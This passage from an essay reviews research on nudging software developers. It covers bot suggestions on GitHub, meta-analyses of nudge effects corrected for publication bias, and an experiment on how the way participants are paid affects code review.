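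Brown and Parnin concluded that bots need better social skills and could learn from nudge theory. The developers' comments suggest a simpler explanation, that the changes caused practical problems. Eight comments were about the proposal breaking the project's build, the automatic process that turns source code into a working program, and five were about the bot messing up the layout of a configuration file. Refusing a change that breaks the build is sensible. Some of the errors were real faults that the tool had found, but a maintainer who must fix them all before anything works again has good reason to wait.

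*Sorry to Bother You Again* (Brown and Parnin, 2020), the sequel, recommends making bots' advice easy to act on, informative, and well placed and timed. Brown and Parnin showed 15 developers the same correction as an ordinary comment and as a GitHub "suggested change", which the developer can apply with one click. All 15 preferred the suggested change. But a perfectly rational developer would prefer it too, because it gives the same advice and saves work.

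In *Digital Nudges for Encouraging Developer Behaviors*, Brown (2021) found that developers in real projects accepted 60% of 17,712 suggested changes, which can be applied with a click, but only 1% of 6,937 review comments that contained code. However, reviewers chose which form to use, and probably used suggested changes for small, uncontroversial corrections. The 1% also looks too low, because a click leaves a clear record, but it is difficult to tell from a project's history whether someone followed a comment by editing the code by hand.

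One-click suggestions have not clearly made reviews faster. In Brown's data, pull requests with code suggestions of either kind took 16 days to merge on average, compared with 6 days for those without, and developers merged about 69% of each group. Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, studied 46 GitHub projects and found that pull requests with suggestions were merged more often but took longer to resolve. The longer times may be because difficult changes attract more suggestions.

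Saving a few minutes matters more when a developer has more worthwhile work to choose from. Suppose a review comment suggests renaming a variable, which would save colleagues 2 minutes of reading. A rational developer should leave the name alone if changing it by hand takes 3 minutes, but accept the suggestion if a button does it in ten seconds. A nudge, by the usual definition, doesn't change incentives much, yet the button saves about two hours for someone with forty such comments. A better test of a nudge would offer "accept" and "reject" buttons that take equal effort and vary which is already selected. If this changed what developers chose, saved time could hardly be the reason.

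### Whether nudges work in general

Large claims for nudges have held up poorly outside software. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined over 400 results from about 200 publications, covering more than two million people. They found that nudges changed behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations on average, enough to put the typical nudged person ahead of 67% of people who were not nudged. But they also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than those that do not.

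Publication bias alone can produce an average of this size. Suppose many researchers test a nudge that has no effect, each comparing 50 people who receive it with 50 who don't. By chance, about one trial in forty will find a statistically significant benefit, which with 100 people requires a difference of at least 0.39 standard deviations. If only those trials are published, the average published effect will be about 0.47 standard deviations.

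Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same results with a method that estimates how strongly publication depended on the findings. Their corrected average effect was 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. With an effect of that size, a typical person given a nudge would be ahead of only about 52% of people without one. The average also combines methods as different as reminders, labels and default options, so a value near zero is compatible with some nudges working well and many doing nothing.

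Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided most publication bias by obtaining the full records of two American organisations that run nudge trials for governments. In 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average. The average in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points.

The trials at Microsoft and Meta were too large for chance to explain effects like those in the example of 50 people. But companies can choose which experiments to publish, and Meta's result for time in review was barely statistically significant. Meta's 7% is the safer guess for a company considering a reminder bot, and even that could be worthwhile because reminders cost almost nothing to send.

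### Paying people to find bugs

Economists usually pay participants according to their results, so that a careless answer costs something. Software engineering researchers rarely do. Bershadskyy and colleagues (2025), in *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation*, tested whether the method of payment changes how people review code. At a German university, 67 people looked for three planted bugs in a short Java program and ticked the lines they thought were wrong. Everyone could stop when they liked. The researchers randomly assigned them to three pay schemes that they expected to cost about the same:

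- a fixed sum;
- a fixed sum plus a bonus that depended on how many bugs the other people in the session found, based on the mix of salary and company bonus that practitioners preferred in a survey;
- a scheme meant to imitate unpaid open source work, with a large bonus for finding all the bugs and deductions for time and for each line ticked.

They scored each person with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed bugs and false alarms:

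F1 = 2 × bugs found / (2 × bugs found + false alarms + bugs missed)

Someone who finds one of the three bugs and wrongly ticks three sound lines scores 2/(2 + 3 + 2) = 0.29. The researchers predicted that people would do better when their pay depended on results. The averages went the other way:

| Pay scheme | Average F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 0.26 | 16 min 22 s |
| Team bonus | 0.15 | 20 min 39 s |
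| Open source | 0.16 | 12 min 25 s |

None of the differences in F1 were statistically significant. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of more than about 1.16 standard deviations, so it does not show that fixed pay makes people better reviewers, or that the method of payment makes no difference. The only significant difference was that people with the team bonus spent two thirds longer on the task than those with the open source scheme.

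The short times under the open source scheme are what one would expect from rational participants. Suppose ten more minutes would raise the chance of finding all three bugs from 5% to 15%, and the bonus is 30 euros. The extra time is worth 3 euros, so anyone who loses more than that by staying should leave. The participants' low scores don't mean they failed, because the scheme did not pay for a high F1.

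The team bonus is harder to explain this way. It depended on what the others found, so a selfish participant had no more reason to work hard than someone paid a fixed sum. Yet this group took the longest and reported somewhat more engagement, distress and worry. Bershadskyy and colleagues suggest social pressure as the cause, which fits people who care about letting colleagues down. A rational agent can care about that too, but a model that includes only money would leave this out.

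The result on time matters more than the result on scores for interpreting earlier unpaid experiments. Payment is most likely to affect studies that measure effort, such as how many objections a designer thinks of before stopping or how many unusual cases a tester tries. The professionals who spent four or five minutes judging an imaginary ticketing system might have kept going if each valid objection had earned them money, or if the system had been their own. Even if they had, that would not show that they were wrong to stop when continuing earned them nothing.

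The lack of payment matters less in experiments that compare two wordings or two anchors, because it applies to both groups. Low stakes could still make an effect larger or smaller than it would be at work, which may partly explain why irrelevant information had so little influence on the companies that Jørgensen and Grimstad paid for real estimates. Researchers could test this by repeating an anchoring experiment with developers, paying half of them for accuracy and the other half a fixed sum, and having someone carry out the task so that the estimates can be checked.
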